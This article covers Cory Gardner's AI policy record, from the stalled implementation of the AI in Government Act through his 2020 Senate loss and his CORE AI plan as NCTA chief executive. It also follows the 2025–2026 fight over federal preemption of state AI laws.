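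OPM declined to create the job series. It argued that a single series for AI was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions," and planned a guide to help agencies classify AI jobs across several existing categories. The argument has some merit, since a statistician who builds models at a health agency and an engineer who secures AI systems at the Energy Department may need quite different qualifications. But the act allowed for this by letting OPM update an existing series instead, and OPM did not do that either. OPM maintained that its guide would satisfy the law. GAO disagreed and kept its recommendation open.

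Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for giving agencies a faster way to hire AI specialists but criticized its "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" on the act. He said that without a forecast and a job series, the Biden administration's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip."

Judging by GAO's later figures, little had changed by July 2025. In 2023 GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on AI requirements in laws, executive orders and OMB guidance. Agencies had carried out four by then, with one at OMB, two at OPM and one at the Transportation Department. GAO had already marked the OMB and OPM recommendations as complete in 2024, and none of those three concerned the AI in Government Act. GAO therefore still considered OPM's job series and OMB's guidance incomplete more than four years after the act became law. The overall count is a less useful measure of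 the act because many of the other recommendations were about agencies' lists of AI uses, which the act does not require.

There is no sign that OPM has created or updated a series since then.

### The AI Center of Excellence after 2025

GSA met its main duty under the act on time because it had already set up the AI Center of Excellence in the autumn of 2019, more than a year before the act passed. Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who managed the bill on the House floor, said that it would "codify" the center, giving an existing program a basis in law. GAO counted the requirement as met in 2023 because the center existed, but its existence shows little about how much it helped other agencies. The annual briefings that Congress cut from the bill would have been the obvious source of that information.

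The center's legal mandate was due to end on 27 December 2025. In September 2025 GAO still listed it as ending that December, and Congress does not appear to have renewed it. GSA's publications do not make clear whether the center still operates. GSA's *SI governance*, a page last updated on 16 October 2026, names a chief SI officer, a governance board and an oversight committee, but does not mention the AI Center of Excellence. The page uses "SI," for "super intelligence," where earlier pages had "AI." The omission is weak evidence that the center has closed, because the page is about how GSA manages its own AI.

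GSA has continued its wider work on AI. In *AI in Action* (2025), published four days after the mandate was due to end, the agency described its efforts as "full speed ahead." It runs USAi, a shared platform that supplies AI tools to other agencies. FedScoop reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that GSA was converting the platform from a free service to a paid one in October 2026, and that an official said agencies would be paying to have purchasing and testing handled for them. The same month, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued rules for AI in new contracts that its buyers could apply at once, before the formal rulemaking. Helping agencies buy and use AI was much of what the act had asked the center to do.

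GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. The act's sponsors wanted more adoption, but the increase coincided with the rapid spread of commercial chatbots, so it cannot be credited to the center.

GSA can also advise agencies under a separate law of 3 December 2020, which established its Centers of Excellence program. The program helps agencies modernize their technology at their request and for a fee, and the law lists AI among the subjects it may cover. The law expires in December 2027.

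## Defeat in 2020 and the move to industry

Gardner lost his Senate seat on 3 November 2020 to John Hickenlooper, a Democrat and former two-term governor. The Colorado Secretary of State's *General Election* gives the result as 1,731,114 votes to 1,429,492, or 53.5% to 44.2%. Turnout was far higher than in 2014, when there was no presidential race. Gardner received about 446,000 more votes than in 2014, but the Democratic vote rose by about 787,000. He lost Denver by 225,000 votes and the large suburban counties of Arapahoe and Jefferson by a combined 120,000. He also lost Larimer County, part of the district that first elected him to Congress.

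### Trump and the 2020 campaign

Colorado had moved toward the Democrats since 2014, and Trump was unpopular there. In his first Senate race, Gardner had promised voters that "when my party's wrong, I'll say it." He had once called Trump a "buffoon" and refused to support him in 2016, but endorsed him in January 2019, according to The Colorado Sun (2020). In a 2020 debate, Gardner called Trump an ethical and moral man.

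Critics also complained that he avoided town halls. For four years, activists took a cardboard cutout of him, "Cardboard Cory," around the state.

Gardner campaigned mainly on the Great American Outdoors Act, a 2020 law that pays for public lands projects and repairs to national parks. He had also helped pass a law creating a national suicide hotline. According to the Sun, his support for Trump helped him pass both. Hickenlooper's campaign had expected Gardner to say more about the rest of his record.

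Hickenlooper had raised nearly $40 million by mid-October, and Gardner nearly $27 million. Outside Republican groups spent almost $21 million, mostly on attacks that featured Hickenlooper's two violations of state ethics law. Gardner's team thought the race was tightening until Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September. The prospect of a stronger conservative majority on the court energized Democrats. Gardner voted to confirm Ginsburg's successor, Amy Coney Barrett.

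Ken Salazar, a former Democratic senator and an ally of Hickenlooper, blamed Gardner's defeat on his decision to embrace Trump. The state's shift toward Democrats probably mattered more. Trump lost Colorado by 13.5 points and received about 65,000 fewer votes than Gardner, according to figures from the Colorado Secretary of State. To win, Gardner would have needed about 151,000 Hickenlooper voters to switch to him, without losing Republicans who would have resented a break with the president.

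### From the Senate to NCTA

In June 2021 Gardner joined the board of advisers of the lobbying firm Michael Best Strategies (General Counsel News, *Former U.S. Senator Cory Gardner Joins Board of Advisors*, 2021). Reince Priebus, Trump's first White House chief of staff, ran the firm. 9News reported that Gardner would advise clients and work on business development and public policy.

In 2022 he became chief political affairs strategist at the Crypto Council for Innovation, a cryptocurrency trade group. The council said he would lead political strategy and would not lobby lawmakers, according to The Hill's *Ex-Sen. Cory Gardner joins crypto lobbying group*. In Fox Business' *Former GOP lawmaker urges Congress to pass regulations for crypto industry*, he argued that if the United States did not lead on cryptocurrency rules, another country would. He later made much the same argument about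 AI.

Gardner returned to Republican fundraising as chairman of the Senate Leadership Fund, the main outside group supporting the party's Senate candidates. Johnson (2024) reported his selection that December, as allies of John Thune, the incoming majority leader, took over the group. The majority leader largely decides which bills the Senate votes on, so a connection to Thune is valuable to a lobbyist.

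Gardner became president and chief executive of NCTA on 22 September 2025, succeeding Michael Powell, who had led the association for nearly 15 years. NCTA's *Former U.S. Senator and Congressman Cory Gardner Named President & CEO* cited his committee work on technology and telecommunications in both chambers. Mark Greatrex, NCTA's board chair and the president of Cox Communications, praised Gardner's "bipartisan approach, strategic relationships, and deep understanding of the policy landscape."

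Techdirt's *Former Republican Senator Cory Gardner Becomes The Cable Industry's Top Lobbyist* called the appointment an example of the revolving door, in which officials take jobs with the industries they once oversaw. Powell chaired the FCC before joining NCTA, and Ajit Pai, another former FCC chairman, now leads the wireless industry's association. Former senators have also run the trade groups for film studios and broadcasters.

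Critics of the revolving door worry that officials will favor future employers while in office and sell their access after leaving. Techdirt offered little evidence that Gardner had favored a future employer. It listed decisions by Republicans in general, many made after he left Congress. He also joined NCTA more than four years after leaving the Senate, well past the two-year ban on former senators lobbying Congress. The concern about access is better founded, since NCTA's chairman cited Gardner's relationships as a reason for hiring him. Gardner has since lobbied for the association in person, as has a former aide from his congressional offices.

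### CORE AI

On 9 February 2026 Gardner presented a six-part AI policy plan called CORE AI at State of the Net, an internet policy conference. NCTA's *State of the Net* (2026) is the full text of the speech. He said the plan was meant to keep the cable industry "at the cutting-edge of AI," an openly commercial aim. Gardner used "CORE" as a play on the phrase "core to AI," and it does not appear to be an acronym.

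Gardner's first point was that broadband networks are the "backbone" of AI. He asked the government to treat them as critical national security infrastructure and include them in every national AI plan. NCTA's operators own many of these networks, and Gardner said they had invested more than $355 billion in them over 20 years. Official recognition could help the operators when they seek permits, radio spectrum or public money, though he did not ask for a particular law or subsidy.

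Most AI services need an internet connection, but a typed question to a chatbot uses very little capacity, and much of the heaviest AI traffic stays inside data centers or runs between them. Gardner also said that the cost per megabit had fallen by 98% in two decades and that the average bill was about $75 a month. The 98% drop mostly reflects faster speeds and does not mean that household bills have fallen by nearly as much.

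Gardner then warned that a "patchwork" of state laws was restricting companies that supply or use AI. He said industry could write its own voluntary standards, and that states such as California, Colorado and Utah should work with the companies affected, including infrastructure companies. Many cable operators do business in several states and use AI to manage traffic and find faults, so uniform or lighter rules would lower their costs. Gardner did not go as far as asking Congress to override state laws, but NCTA's policy page, *America's broadband networks power AI innovation*, comes closer to that by calling for "a consistent national framework."

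He asked for steady federal investment in research that does not depend on "the ebb and flow of legislative calendars," and cited his work on the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act. He wanted the research applied, in part, to better sharing of radio spectrum, including in the lower 7 GHz band. Wi-Fi runs on unlicensed frequencies that anyone may use, while mobile companies usually prefer exclusive licenses. Cable companies now sell mobile service, and Gardner said they carried 90% of mobile traffic over their Wi-Fi networks. More room for Wi-Fi would reduce their need to pay other companies for mobile capacity. His members would therefore be among the first to gain from the research, though it could have wider benefits.

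Gardner's fourth point was mainly that the government should leave copyright law alone. AI developers train models on large amounts of text, images and video, and they often argue that this is fair use, which requires no permission from copyright holders. Gardner opposed a new exception for AI and wanted courts to keep deciding case by case. He also pointed to licensing deals between AI companies and creators. By his figures, NCTA's programmers have spent more than $528 billion on entertainment over 20 years. They could charge developers for training on that material if courts rule that permission is needed.

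Gardner called strong copyright protections "core to AI alignment that protects investment, open innovation, and ingenuity." He seems to have meant a policy that balances the interests of AI companies and copyright owners. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act as their designers or users intend, which copyright protection does not achieve. A developer could license every work in its training data and still produce a model that deceives its users. NCTA repeated Gardner's phrase in its summary of the speech but does not use it when arguing for copyright on its policy page.

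Gardner asked for more workforce education, training and reskilling in fields such as network operations, edge computing (processing data close to its users) and managing data infrastructure. Broadband companies hire for these jobs, so public programs could save them some training costs. He did not name a program or say how much the government should spend.

Gardner's last point, broad use of AI, was the vaguest. He called for a "common national understanding" of how to apply AI to current problems, and said the country must also solve the problems AI would create "in the minds and working reality of humanity." He cited Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who had argued that society was not intellectually prepared for AI. Wider use of AI would increase demand for broadband. As in his Senate statements on AI, Gardner acknowledged risks in general terms but proposed no safeguard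 against any particular one.

### China, spectrum and memory chips

Gardner had already argued for connectivity in an October 2025 Fox News article, which presented American broadband as a "secret weapon to crush China in the global AI race," according to NCTA's *Cory Gardner Op-Ed*. He wrote that the Chinese government was building networks under a national plan and trying to replace American Wi-Fi standards with its own. He warned that any Chinese lead in internet infrastructure would soon bring a lead in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NCTA CEO* (2025). He called for a better national policy on unlicensed spectrum.

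The argument does not adequately support its link between networks and AI. Gardner himself wrote that cable already offered gigabit speeds to 87% of American homes. If so, home broadband is unlikely to decide whether the United States or China builds the better AI models. A country could have excellent home internet and still lack the chips, electricity or researchers to build them.

He gave a more concrete example at the University of Colorado's Silicon Flatirons conference in 2026. The United States reserves the whole 6 GHz band for unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. In *NCTA President & CEO Cory Gardner Keynote Speech at the Silicon Flatirons*, Gardner (2026) accused the Chinese equipment maker Huawei of trying to persuade other countries to license the band instead. He expected the dispute to continue at the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai, where governments negotiate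 international rules on spectrum. But mobile operators in Europe have also sought part of the band, so the dispute is a commercial one between Wi-Fi and mobile companies as well as a contest between the United States and China.

In the same speech, Gardner said AI already helps cable operators route traffic, improve security and locate damage, including lines cut by thieves who mistake cable for copper. He also cited EAGLE-Net, the Colorado network he had criticized in the House, as an example of public money spent on places that already had service. He recalled that Lawrence Strickling, then head of NTIA, had shared his concern. Strickling was more defensive, however, when Gardner questioned him in 2013.

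In a *National Review* article, also from 2026, Gardner compared AI with the tractor, which some farmers resisted in the 1930s. NCTA's *Cory Gardner in National Review* quotes him as saying the winner of the AI revolution will be "who builds and protects the infrastructure that makes AI possible." He praised Trump's Genesis Mission, an executive order on using AI to speed up scientific research, and again opposed state-by-state rules, saying that "AI opportunity shouldn't depend on your zip code." Supporters of regulation could say the same about protection from AI's harms, so this argument supports a strong national law as much as a weak one.

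Later in 2026 he warned about a shortage of memory chips, which are used in broadband equipment. Demand from AI companies had contributed to the shortage. According to NCTA, he said on a podcast that if nobody dealt with it, "advancement is going to slow in terms of innovation and opportunity." NCTA's members may gain customers from AI but also have to pay more for equipment.

### The dispute over state AI laws

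Congress can displace state laws with a federal one, which is known as preemption. Supporters argue that a company should not have to redesign an AI product for each state. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws temporarily while it developed a national framework.

The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The bill count is better evidence of the burden on companies, though laws on different subjects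 do not necessarily conflict.

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, shared industry's concern about a patchwork of state laws. He had reservations about the AI law he signed in 2024 and said that state-by-state rules "would leave consumers worse off overall," as quoted in a letter from Rep. Gabe Evans's office. But Polis wanted a strong national consumer protection policy to replace state laws, while Gardner's plan offered voluntary standards, which companies can ignore or abandon.

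At Silicon Flatirons, Gardner cited the history of his own industry as a precedent. He said that state and local governments had held back cable with a "haphazard patchwork" of rules until Congress passed the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984. He did not mention that cable prices then rose and that Congress restored some regulation of them in 1992. The example supports national rules, but it also shows that Congress can loosen them too far.

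Defenders of state laws say states are acting because Congress has not. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists measures that a proposed ban would have blocked, including a New York proposal to make chatbot companies provide suicide hotline information when a conversation turns to self-harm and a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers opposed a three-year preemption proposal because it would limit their ability to act during rapid technological change.

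Gardner's case is strongest for rules on how developers build and test a model, since they usually release the same model nationwide. It is weaker for rules on how a local employer or landlord uses AI, because states already regulate employment and housing. If Congress blocked state laws without passing adequate rules of its own, AI would be underregulated.

Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws by the end of November 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" laws some of the money that BEAD, the federal broadband program, provides for purposes other than building networks. This is awkward for NCTA, because Gardner has said that more such money would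 be useful for pole replacement and worker training.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025), Michael Bennet, Colorado's other senator during Gardner's term, called the order "a dangerous overreach of power." Brian Schatz, whose AI in Government Act Gardner had cosponsored, introduced a bill to repeal it, the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy announced. Agencies were also slow to carry out the order. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

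States have meanwhile taken different approaches. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful AI models.

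Supporters of preemption in Congress have had to accept more regulation in return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws in force. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely.

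Even the original FRONTIER Act would have done little for most NCTA members. It covers only developers that train very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations, and preserves state rules for companies that just deploy or use AI, which include most cable operators.

Hickenlooper won a second term in November 2026. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he wants safeguards for the most advanced AI models and cited the regulation of nuclear weapons and aircraft as precedents. Gardner favors voluntary standards, but a letter from the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2026) calls for outside evaluation of AI, clear rules for the companies that make it and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.
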